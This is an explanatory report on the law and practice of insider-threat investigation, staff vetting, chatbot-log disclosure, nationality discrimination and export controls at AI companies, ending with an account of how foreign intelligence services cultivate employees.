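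There are also practical reasons for the ban. The server may belong to a hospital that the thieves have hacked, and a company that breaks in could destroy evidence or interfere with an intelligence operation. The company can still block the server's address, cancel the engineer's credentials and ask the hosting firm to preserve the data. A decoy file is riskier if it reports the internet address of the computer that opens it, and very likely illegal if it runs code to search that computer.

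The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act gives a company limited help against its own staff. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the Act merely by misusing information they have permission to access. An engineer who copies files from a folder open to the whole team may have stolen trade secrets without violating the Act.

California's law on recording is stricter than the federal one. Everyone in a confidential conversation must agree before anyone records it, and each violation can cost $5,000 in a civil suit, or three times the actual damages if that is more. In 2006 the state's Supreme Court applied the rule to a brokerage whose staff in Georgia had recorded calls with clients in California, so a company can't avoid the rule by recording from an office in another state.

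If a supposed consultant invites an engineer to a private dinner in San Francisco, the company's security manager might suggest that the engineer wear a wire. California lets one party to a conversation record it secretly to gather evidence of certain crimes, including extortion, kidnapping and bribery, but not espionage or trade-secret theft. The company could argue that a payment for secrets is bribery, but that would be risky. The engineer can safely write notes afterwards, or record the dinner under police or FBI direction, which California law allows.

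California also bars employers from asking staff for the passwords to their personal social media or making them open an account while a manager watches, though employers can always demand the password to a company laptop. The law defines "social media" broadly enough to include private email and text messages. A company investigating alleged misconduct can still ask an employee to hand over personal content that it reasonably believes is relevant, but it can use that content only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

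### Privacy, organising and whistleblowing

The right to privacy in California's constitution restricts private companies as well as the government. Courts weigh how serious an intrusion is against the company's reasons for it, so searching one suspect's work files is easier to defend than searching everyone's messages.

Since 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has also given employees of larger companies the right to know what personal data their employer collects, to get a copy and to ask for corrections or deletion. The employer can keep data it needs for security. New York requires employers to give new hires written notice of any monitoring of email, phone and internet use. Connecticut has a similar rule, with an exception for when the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct and monitoring may produce evidence of it.

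Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union, though it excludes managers and supervisors. Companies cannot spy on that activity, but some of it looks like an insider threat. Engineers who move to an encrypted app, compare salaries and share internal documents about their treatment may be organising. In 2020, federal labour officials accused Google of illegally watching and firing employees who had been organising. Google replied that the employees had abused their access to its internal systems, and the same access logs could be consistent with both accounts.

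Whistleblower laws also give people rights that a confidentiality agreement cannot take away. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. California bans retaliation against staff who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a manager.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protections for employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies developing the most advanced AI models. They can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.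 An insider-risk team that used login records to identify someone who had used the channel would undermine it and give that person strong evidence for a retaliation claim.

The recipients listed in SB 53 do not include journalists, rival companies or outside researchers, so the law does not protect every disclosure that an employee thinks is in the public interest. This matters in disputes like the one Chan (2026) described in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, while they said it was punishing them for putting safety first. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. The public facts do not settle who was right. But a security team that saw documents leaving for an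 outside organisation would need to find out who received them, and why, before treating the sender as a spy.

### Britain and the European Union

European employers have less freedom to monitor staff simply by adopting a policy. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and Britain's version of it, a company must have a lawful reason for monitoring, collect no more than it needs and normally tell staff what it is doing. Employee consent is rarely a valid reason, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. In Germany, elected works councils also have a say over technology that can monitor staff.

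In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings also bind Britain, found a breach of a Romanian engineer's right to private life after his employer read and printed his messages to his fiancée and brother. It ruled this way because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether he knew how closely the company was watching him or whether it could have used a milder method. But in 2019 the same court accepted 10 days of hidden filming at a Spanish supermarket that had lost a lot of stock and reasonably suspected its staff. For similar reasons, a London AI lab could probably defend a short, secret watch on one engineer's file access, but permanent secret surveillance of every employee would be much harder to defend.

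### Interviews

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A company can therefore order an engineer to attend an interview about missing files or undeclared foreign contacts, and dismiss the engineer for refusing to answer. The Fifth Amendment right to silence does not protect the engineer's job, since it applies to compulsion by the government. Contracts and union agreements can add protections. A unionised employee can also insist on having a representative at an interview that might lead to discipline.

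The engineer can leave the interview. An interviewer who locks the door, blocks the way out or takes the engineer's car keys may commit false imprisonment. Courts generally don't treat the threat of dismissal as imprisonment. Threatening to call the police unless the engineer hands over money can be extortion. The company cannot put anyone under oath, and lying to a private employer is not a federal false-statement crime, though it may be a good reason for dismissal.

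### Polygraph tests

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while someone answers questions. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting any lie-detector test, so an AI company cannot give every new researcher a polygraph. The ban also covers software that claims to find stress in a voice. Employers cannot use the results of a lie-detector test or punish someone for refusing one.

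The Act makes an exception for an investigation that is already under way. It allows only polygraphs, and the company must meet all of these conditions:

1. There is a specific incident that caused the business economic loss or injury. The Act names theft, industrial espionage and sabotage as examples. A general worry about spies is not enough.
2. The employee had access to the property in question.
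3. The company has a reasonable suspicion that this employee was involved. Access alone does not normally justify suspicion, so the company cannot test all 60 people who could open a folder.
4. The company gives the employee a signed statement describing the loss, the employee's access and the basis for suspicion. Labor Department rules require it at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays.
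5. The employee receives written notice of the time and place and of the right to consult a lawyer, and can see the questions in advance.
6. A qualified examiner, with a licence where the state requires one, runs a test of at least 90 minutes. The examiner cannot ask about religion, politics, race, sexual behaviour or union views, and the employee can stop at any time.

The company needs other evidence before it can dismiss or discipline an employee who fails the test or refuses to take it. The employee's access, together with the facts that made the company suspicious, can count as that evidence. The company must also interview the employee about the results before acting on them. Without a court order, it can pass information from the test to a government agency only if the employee admitted a crime.

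The conditions require the company to tell a suspect what it thinks happened and why, two days before the test. A spy could use that time to destroy evidence or leave the country. Polygraphs are also unreliable. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two while spying for Moscow. In 2003, the US National Academies concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for screening staff in security agencies, though they were more accurate in investigations of specific incidents.

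Separate provisions for national-security work let the federal government polygraph certain employees of contractors to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the FBI as part of its counterintelligence work, but they do not let the contractor run the tests. So the NSA might polygraph an AI company's engineer who works on an NSA contract, but the company could not use that contract to justify its own test of the engineer or of a colleague who trains commercial models.

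Companies cannot get around the Act by having the police do the testing. An employer can let police test a suspect during working hours, but Labor Department rules forbid the employer to receive the results. State law can be stricter. California employers cannot demand a polygraph as a condition of employment, even when the federal exception applies, but they can ask for one if they tell the employee in writing about the right to refuse. Massachusetts bans employers from asking for one at all.

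### When the suspect uses the company's chatbot

Most employers never see what a suspect asks a chatbot at home, but an AI company may be storing those conversations on its servers. Prosecutors allege that prompts about building, hiding and encrypting a recording device came from a chatbot account that was linked to Alfozan's wife and shared technical identifiers with his own account. When Gioino wrote about the case, it was not publicly known whether the chatbot was ChatGPT. If it was, OpenAI already held some of the most revealing evidence in the case. The complaint does not charge Alfozan's wife, and she had never accepted an employer's monitoring policy.

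A company can treat prompts from an employee's work account or an internal AI tool like any other work record. An employee using a personal account is also a customer, but the Stored Communications Act does not stop a provider from looking at messages on its own service. OpenAI's privacy policy also allows it to monitor "any Content" to prevent illegal activity and protect its systems. Searching a suspect's ChatGPT history therefore appears lawful if the company keeps to its published terms. Browsing the private chats of employees it has no reason to suspect would be harder to justify under those terms or California's privacy law.

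The Stored Communications Act is much stricter about disclosure. It generally forbids a company that provides a covered service to the public from disclosing the contents of users' communications. Congress wrote it in 1986 with email and data storage in mind, so lawyers have had to work out whether it covers chatbots. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argues that it does in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026). She explains that courts have long accepted that data sent between a person and a website is an electronic communication, even with no human at the other end. She also notes that a federal agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT records, though she concedes the agent may simply have copied a standard form. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought the Act probably covers many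 chatbots.

For services that store or process data, the Act protects contents only if the provider isn't allowed to access them for any other purpose. Many AI companies use chats to train their models, so one could argue that this part of the Act doesn't protect those chats. A company would be unwise to rely on that argument before a court has accepted it, partly because the argument would weaken the privacy of all its users.

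If the Act does apply, a company that wants to give a suspect's chats to the FBI without a warrant needs an exception. The one that fits best covers disclosures necessary to protect the provider's own "rights or property". Disclosing a chat in which a user asks how to steal the provider's model weights seems to qualify, but courts have barely tested the exception on chatbots. Another exception covers contents that the provider found "inadvertently" and that appear to relate to a crime. It might apply if an automated abuse filter flagged the conversation, but not if investigators went looking for it. The emergency exception requires a danger of death or serious injury, which theft of a model would rarely involve.

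Users can also consent to disclosure, so companies may point to the privacy terms that users accepted. OpenAI's terms allow it to share data with the government to protect its rights or property, or if it decides that someone has broken the law or its own rules. Anthropic's terms, revised in July 2026, now let it disclose data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for purposes such as stopping illegal activity or protecting its property, according to *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong. The new terms apply to consumer accounts but not to business or developer ones, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). It is doubtful that such a general clause always amounts to consent under the Act, and OpenAI promises in its clause to share data only "in compliance with the law".

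A company's other public statements can be narrower than its privacy policy. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 public documents from six American AI companies. OpenAI's safety notice describes reporting users to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its privacy policy allows disclosure for many more reasons, and none of the six companies explained which kind of document takes priority. A user could reasonably conclude from the safety notice that OpenAI would not report a suspected theft. Cheon and colleagues argue that a threat to property alone should not justify handing private conversations to the state. A company's best reply is that a stolen model could also endanger people, but it would have to show why in the particular case.

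Waiting for legal process is safer. OpenAI's (2026) rules for government requests require a warrant for the contents of chats, and a subpoena or court order for details such as a user's name and payment records. On request, OpenAI will preserve data for 90 days, and for another 90 if asked again. It normally tells users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. That notice could alert a spy, so investigators would want a court order that bars OpenAI from telling the suspect.

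The company can tell the FBI about evidence from its own workplace, such as camera footage and file logs, without revealing any chats. That evidence may be enough for agents to get a warrant for the chatbot account.

If the suspected employee used a rival's chatbot, the company has no right to see the conversations. It could sue the employee and demand copies. A subpoena to the rival would probably fail. The Stored Communications Act likely stops AI providers from handing over chats in civil cases, according to *From Prompt to Production* in Colorado Lawyer.

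### Hewlett-Packard's search for a leaker

An internal inquiry at Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker, went badly wrong in 2006. Someone on the board had been leaking to the press, and in January the news site CNET published details of the company's private strategy discussions. Patricia Dunn, the board's chair, had already ordered an inquiry into earlier leaks, and the company now began another.

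Hewlett-Packard's security staff worked with an outside investigator, who hired a Florida firm to get private phone records. The firm used pretexting, in this case posing as the account holders, sometimes with their Social Security numbers. The targets included directors, employees and nine journalists. Investigators also followed people and searched rubbish. They posed as an unhappy insider and emailed a CNET reporter a file designed to reveal where she forwarded it.

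Kevin Hunsaker, the lawyer who led the inquiry and also oversaw ethics at the company, asked how the investigators got the phone records. When told that they used pretexts and that the practice was "on the edge", he replied, "I shouldn't have asked." In February 2006, Vince Nye, one of the company's own investigators, wrote to colleagues that obtaining the records was "very unethical at the least and probably illegal".

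The inquiry used phone records to identify the source as George Keyworth, a director, who admitted speaking to CNET. But another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest at the methods, and the story became public that September. Dunn, Keyworth, Hunsaker and the company's general counsel left within weeks. Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case brought by California's attorney general.

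California also charged Dunn, Hunsaker and three outside investigators with crimes including identity theft. A judge dismissed the case against Dunn, and no one went to prison in the state case. Bryan Wagner, who had obtained some of the records, pleaded guilty to federal charges and was sentenced to three months in prison in 2012.

Some of those involved believed, or chose to believe, that pretexting for phone records was legal. Congress made it clearly illegal with the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act, which became law in January 2007 and set a maximum prison sentence of 10 years. A company that wants to know whom an engineer has been calling on a private phone can ask the engineer or take its evidence to the FBI, which can obtain the records lawfully.

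## Screening staff without a security clearance system

A company can most easily ask an engineer for personal information before the job starts, because it can turn down an applicant who refuses to answer. Even then, it can ask and search for much less than the government does before granting a security clearance. It also cannot request clearances for staff who work only on commercial models, because an agency must need the person to see classified information. The person must also almost always be a US citizen.

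### Background checks and clearances compared

An applicant for a clearance has traditionally filled in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It covers ten years of homes and jobs, foreign travel, debts, illegal drug use, relatives' citizenship and close contacts with foreigners. Lying on the form is a federal crime. A company's form typically covers past addresses, jobs and degrees, and the worst penalty for lying on it is usually losing the job. The company can add questions, within limits. For example, federal disability law bans medical questions before a job offer, and California bans most employers from asking about past cannabis use.

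Government investigators compare a clearance applicant's fingerprints with the FBI's criminal records and can search intelligence files. An AI company generally has access to neither. It pays a screening firm to search court records, confirm degrees and past jobs, and sometimes obtain a credit report. These searches work best for people who have spent their adult lives in the United States. If an engineer arrived from abroad last year, the firm may find almost nothing, and its report can look the same as the report on a longtime resident with no criminal record.

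For a Top Secret clearance, investigators normally interview the applicant and then speak to neighbours, colleagues and former spouses, including people the applicant did not suggest. A company usually calls two or three referees whom the applicant chose. Some agencies also use a polygraph, which private companies cannot use in hiring.

Officials who decide security clearances weigh foreign ties under written guidelines. A mother in Shanghai does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials consider how close the two are, whether she works for the state, how the Chinese government might use her, and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. If doubt remains, they must refuse the clearance. A company has no agreed standard for weighing foreign ties and no classified reporting to draw on, and a manager who marks down an applicant for having a Chinese mother risks a discrimination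 claim.

The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten. It has largely replaced these reviews with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records for new entries about them. An arrest or a sudden large debt can prompt a review within days. Cleared staff must also report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts. Many companies check employees only once, at hiring. They can pay for repeat checks or alerts about new arrests if employees have agreed, though lawyers commonly read California law as requiring a new notice for each report.

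A contractor's employee who faces losing a clearance normally receives written reasons and can reply, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and appeal to a board. Courts rarely question the decision, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance. A job applicant rejected by a private company can correct mistakes in a background report but usually cannot challenge the decision except by suing for discrimination.

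A clearance does not guarantee loyalty. Ames and Hanssen both held one throughout the years they spied for Moscow. Continuous vetting would probably have detected some of Ames's unexplained wealth, but it is less useful against a spy who is careful with money.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs background reports that an employer buys from an outside firm. The employer must:

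1. tell the applicant, in a document containing nothing else, that it may obtain a report
2. get the applicant's written permission
3. send the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of it
4. confirm the rejection afterwards, name the screening firm and explain how to dispute errors.

Small mistakes can be expensive. In 2017, a federal appeals court held that an employer had wilfully broken the Act by adding a liability waiver to the first document. Wilful violations can cost an employer $100 to $1,000 per applicant, plus punitive damages.

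The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally bars screening firms from reporting arrests more than seven years old, but this limit doesn't apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more, which include almost every research job at an AI company. California still bars most reports of convictions older than seven years. It also restricts employers' use of credit reports, with an exception for jobs that involve trade secrets.

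Step 3 creates a problem for counterintelligence. Suppose a company pays a specialist firm to search Chinese-language records, and the firm finds that an applicant has hidden a position at a military university. If the Act covers the firm's report, the company must show it to the applicant before rejecting them. If a foreign service sent the applicant, it then learns what exposed them. Federal agencies can delay this notice in some national security investigations, but companies cannot. The Act does not cover searches by the company's own staff, which is one reason to employ people who can read foreign-language records.

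### What a company may do about nationality

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin (the country that a person or their ancestors came from). It does not ban discrimination by citizenship itself, but the Supreme Court said in 1973 that a citizenship rule is illegal if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A company that rejected Chinese citizens but accepted Canadians would have trouble showing that its rule was only about citizenship.

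Title VII's national-security exception applies when a federal statute or presidential order sets up a security programme, the programme imposes a requirement for a job or for access to a site, and the person has not met that requirement. The exception would protect a company that turned down an engineer for a classified project because the government had refused a clearance, but not a company that invented its own "internal clearance" and refused it to people born in China.

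Section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code bans employers with at least four staff from discriminating by citizenship in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. An employer can prefer a citizen to an equally qualified foreigner. It can also restrict a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires that, but not only because it fears espionage.

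A blanket ban on Chinese nationals would be legally dangerous, even in the jobs with the most access to model weights. Title VII protects an engineer born in Shanghai from bias over her origin, whether she is an American citizen, has a green card or has a temporary work visa. Section 1324b adds protection for citizens and usually for green-card holders. A visa holder may also be able to sue under section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866 that federal appeals courts covering California and New York have applied to discrimination against non-citizens. California regulations further restrict discrimination over immigration status.

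In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, but it also allows anyone to take proportionate steps to safeguard national security. A London lab does not need a government security programme to use that exception, though it would have to convince a tribunal that the step was proportionate.

### Export controls and model weights

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). If a chip-making technique needs a licence for export to China, a company in California needs a licence before it teaches the technique to a Chinese engineer on a work visa. The rules do not treat permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum as foreign persons, so the rules give a company no reason to exclude them.

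Screening staff to comply with export controls can expose an employer to discrimination claims. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims that its export-control screening had led it to demand unnecessary documents from permanent residents. The Justice Department sued SpaceX that year for allegedly discouraging refugees and people granted asylum from applying, but dropped the case in 2025.

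No export classification now covers model weights specifically. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, as GAO explained. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, removed the classification for weights, 4E091. General bans, such as those on exports for foreign military intelligence, can still apply.

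The department has also acted without a classification. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

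On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the order for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

The order's legal basis was disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented, because the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. In August, five Democratic senators asked whether the administration planned to again use export controls against foreigners inside the United States, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

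A company therefore needs an accurate list of which employees count as foreign persons under the export rules and what each of them can access, in case the government issues another order. It should keep that list away from hiring managers. Once the government lifts an order, the company loses its legal reason for treating those employees differently.

### Applicants using false identities

In its 2026 stock-market filing, Anthropic warned about applicants with false identities but did not say who they worked for or whether it had hired any of them. According to Constantin, the company also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

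The best-documented schemes involve North Koreans who get remote technology jobs with stolen or borrowed American identities. The main purpose is to earn money for the North Korean government, but some of the workers have stolen data or demanded ransoms. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, kept company laptops at her home so that workers abroad could control them and appear to be in the United States. Her scheme reached more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million. In 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

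In another case, prosecutors said a worker abroad had used such a job to access export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A worker who takes the job for its salary can still obtain secrets and could later pass them to an intelligence service.

An ordinary background check may miss an applicant who is using a stolen identity, because the identity belongs to a real person with a clean record. In 2024, KnowBe4, a Florida company that sells security training, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The engineer was a North Korean using a stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the deception after the laptop it had sent him began loading malware. The company reported no loss of data.

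The most useful checks confirm that the person doing the job is who they claim to be. A company can ask for an original identity document at a face-to-face meeting, then make sure the same person collects the laptop and turns up for work. It can call former employers on numbers it finds itself, because an accomplice may answer the ones on the application. It can also check the laptop for remote-control devices and question a last-minute change of delivery address.

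The company should run the same identity checks on every applicant for the same kind of job. 8 U.S.C. § 1324b bans employers from demanding extra documents to prove the right to work because of a person's citizenship or national origin. Identity checks will not expose a real engineer with a real degree who applies under their own name after being recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

### The Banks–Grassley letters

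On April 29, 2026, Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. They were partly concerned that insiders might take AI secrets without any hacking, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026).

*Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the full letter, which contains nine questions. The senators asked each company how it vets and monitors staff with privileged access, how many people can reach model weights or closely related assets, and how that number has changed. They asked how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of those have such access, and which roles, if any, it closes to them. They also asked whether the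 company could protect its weights from China and when it would tell the government about a suspected theft.

The senators asked for written answers by May 26. No company appears to have published a reply by early December 2026, though some may have answered privately.

If a company answers the question about closed roles by naming one that is closed to all Chinese nationals, it may be admitting to illegal discrimination, unless a law or government contract requires the restriction. If it names none, it may look careless to the senators. A count of Chinese nationals could also mislead, because it includes permanent residents who have lived in America for 20 years but leaves out an American citizen whose parents in Beijing are vulnerable to threats. The total number of people who can copy the weights is a better measure of the risk.

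### The dispute over Chinese staff

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support state intelligence work. Chinese researchers at American labs can still refuse a request or report it to the FBI, so Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, went too far in telling a House committee that the law left them "little choice but to comply". But refusing may have consequences. Chinese officials have pressured relatives to influence people abroad, and they don't need a statute to threaten a father's job or pension. An American with no family in China is much less exposed to this kind of coercion.

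Mahmood, who works for the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, also argued that the potential problem is large. He cited an estimate that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and inferred that the vast majority of them were Chinese nationals. The estimate dates from 2022 and includes researchers who don't work at AI companies. It doesn't show how many have since become US citizens or how many have access to model weights.

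Both Mahmood and the senators cite Ding's theft from Google. Mahmood told Congress that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had sparked the theft. The senators, citing the Justice Department, instead said Ding was motivated by Chinese policies to build up the country's AI industry. Ding had also founded his own company in China, which suggests ambition more than fear for his family. His conviction is good evidence that staff steal AI secrets for use in China, but weak evidence about whether they are coerced.

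The Justice Department has already tried a programme focused on one country, the China Initiative, which it launched in 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Some cases were serious, such as that of Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who was convicted in 2021 of plotting to steal aviation secrets. But prosecutors also accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts, and several of those cases collapsed. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

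MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases from the Justice Department's China Initiative in 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though many of the others were abroad and out of reach. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no bias in the department's decisions but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

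That perception can drive away talent. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States for a 2023 paper, and 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, so the true figure could be lower. A company that treats Chinese researchers as suspects could also lose their help in reporting approaches made on China's behalf, which they are the most likely to receive.

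Some lawmakers want stricter limits anyway. IANS's *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026) reports that Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee have introduced the GATE Act to restrict access to the government's national laboratories, which Chinese nationals visited more than 5,000 times in fiscal 2025. Congress can set such rules for government laboratories, but an AI company cannot exempt itself from employment law.

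Nationality has some predictive value. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours more immigration, counted 1,485 people who spied in the United States between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, a far higher proportion than in the population as a whole. But 583 were born in America. The count also includes only spies who were identified, so it partly reflects where investigators looked.

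The bigger difficulty for an employer is that spies are rare in every group. Suppose a company employs 500 Chinese nationals and a foreign service controls two of them. Banning Chinese nationals would remove 498 innocent people and still miss any spy of another nationality. China has recruited Americans with no Chinese background, including Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer convicted in 2018. The evidence supports asking people with sensitive access about pressure on them and their ties to foreign governments, but not using nationality as a substitute for those questions.

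### Matching the checks to the access

Mahmood's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026) quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that thousands of people could reach the most important secrets with "basically no background-checking". His complaint applies to staff of every nationality. Anthropic now says it has strict vetting and access controls, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

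A sensible system would base the checks for each role on what that role gives someone access to. The following design would suit a large American AI company.

| Access | Checks before access begins | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office systems and no sensitive research | Identity in person, right to work, past jobs, degrees and criminal records | When the role changes |
| Training methods, unreleased research or chip plans | The same, plus references the company finds itself, and a declaration of outside jobs, investments and foreign state funding | Declaration every year |
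| Power to copy model weights, change security controls or read staff investigation files | The same, plus a credit report where lawful and a long interview about debts, conflicts of interest and pressure from any government | Full review every year or two, and after a serious warning sign |
| Classified or export-controlled work | Whatever the contract, licence or clearance requires | As the government requires |

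The same checks should apply to contractors, cleaners with keys to sensitive rooms and senior executives. A company could ask all of them, "Has anyone acting for a government asked you for information about your work?" It should not ask where their parents were born. An engineer who reports threats against a relative needs help and perhaps a temporary change of access. If the company fires that engineer, the next one who is threatened will not report it.

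Someone outside the hiring team should review refusals, hear appeals, and keep a record of the reasons. The reviewer should also compare refusal rates by national origin, because a rule that looks neutral can still exclude one group without a good reason. The government can help with some vetting under the presidential memorandum NSPM-11, but the company remains responsible for its employment decisions.

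Deep checks are slow and intrusive, so the company should first reduce the number of people who need them. According to Constantin, Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Limiting digital access matters more than limiting physical access. If 400 engineers can run a model but only 12 can copy its weights, the company has time to interview those 12 properly. It should also require two of them to approve any transfer, since someone who was honest at the interview may be recruited a year later.

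## Noticing that a foreign state is cultivating an employee

To recruit an employee, a foreign intelligence officer or an intermediary usually gets to know them over months, until a request for confidential material feels like one more favour. Much of this cultivation happens at conferences, on LinkedIn or over dinner, where the company's logs don't record it, so the company may learn of it only if the employee reports it.

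### From selection to direction

A foreign intelligence service starts by choosing someone who has access to what it wants and might have a reason to help. Research papers, conference programmes and LinkedIn profiles show who works on training methods or chip design, and a job advert can get these people to identify themselves. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent for Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a fake consulting firm. He received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from US military and government staff with security clearances. His handlers wanted people who were short of money or unhappy at work.

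First contact usually has an innocent explanation. *DOGE Danger*, published by ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes four fake firms that advertised on LinkedIn in 2025 for people with government experience. They included RiverMerge Strategies and Tsubasa Insight, and claimed to be in places including Colorado, Singapore and Japan. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, traced them to Smiao Intelligence, a Chinese company, and concluded that Chinese intelligence was behind them. Its analyst told Reuters that the network also targeted AI researchers. Reuters could not establish a link to the Chinese government or find out whether the firms had recruited anyone.

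Clumsy English used to expose fake firms. Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division, has warned that foreign officers now use AI-generated personas and online consultancies, according to an account of his remarks by the law firm Steptoe. AI also makes it easy to write to 500 researchers individually, mentioning each one's latest paper. Spies were approaching people online in large numbers even before these tools were common. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2023 that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

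Some approaches still happen in person. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation in which an engineer in Google's AI division described meeting a woman at a New York gym. She said her home town in California was close to his, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her to Google's security team. He later learned she was most likely a spy, though the basis for that judgement is not public.

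The contact then asks for harmless favours, often paid. Rozhavsky's examples of first tasks were research papers and policy analyses. In 2017, a Chinese university invited an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines, to give a talk, for which he received $3,500. One of his hosts was Yanjun Xu of the Ministry of State Security, who used a false name. Small payments get the employee used to taking money from the contact. If the employee hides them from the company, the intelligence service can later threaten to reveal them.

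The requests then become more sensitive. A "client" who liked a summary of published research may ask how many chips a company uses for training, who leads a particular team or which experiments failed. Xu eventually asked the GE engineer for a list of the files on his work computer, which would have helped Xu decide what to ask for next. Eric O'Neill, the former FBI operative quoted in Ma's article, lists other warning signs: a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets.

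By the last stage, the employee is following the service's instructions. A supposed recruiter contacted Kevin Mallory, the former CIA officer, on LinkedIn in early 2017. Within about three months, Mallory had travelled to Shanghai twice and was sending classified material on a phone his Chinese contacts had given him.

Real cases often skip a stage or combine two. The table shows who might notice each one.

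| Stage | Employee and colleagues | Company records | LinkedIn, banks and other firms | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Usually nothing | Visits to public staff pages, at most | One account searching for or messaging many researchers | A foreign service's list of targets, if an agency has a source there |
| First contact | An odd message or a convenient coincidence | Approaches sent to a work address | The fake profile, where it logs in from and whom else it contacts | The same name or persona in another case |
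| Harmless favours | A fee, a free trip or a generous new friend | Leave, and any outside work the employee declares | Payments and travel bookings | An officer's messages about how the relationship is going |
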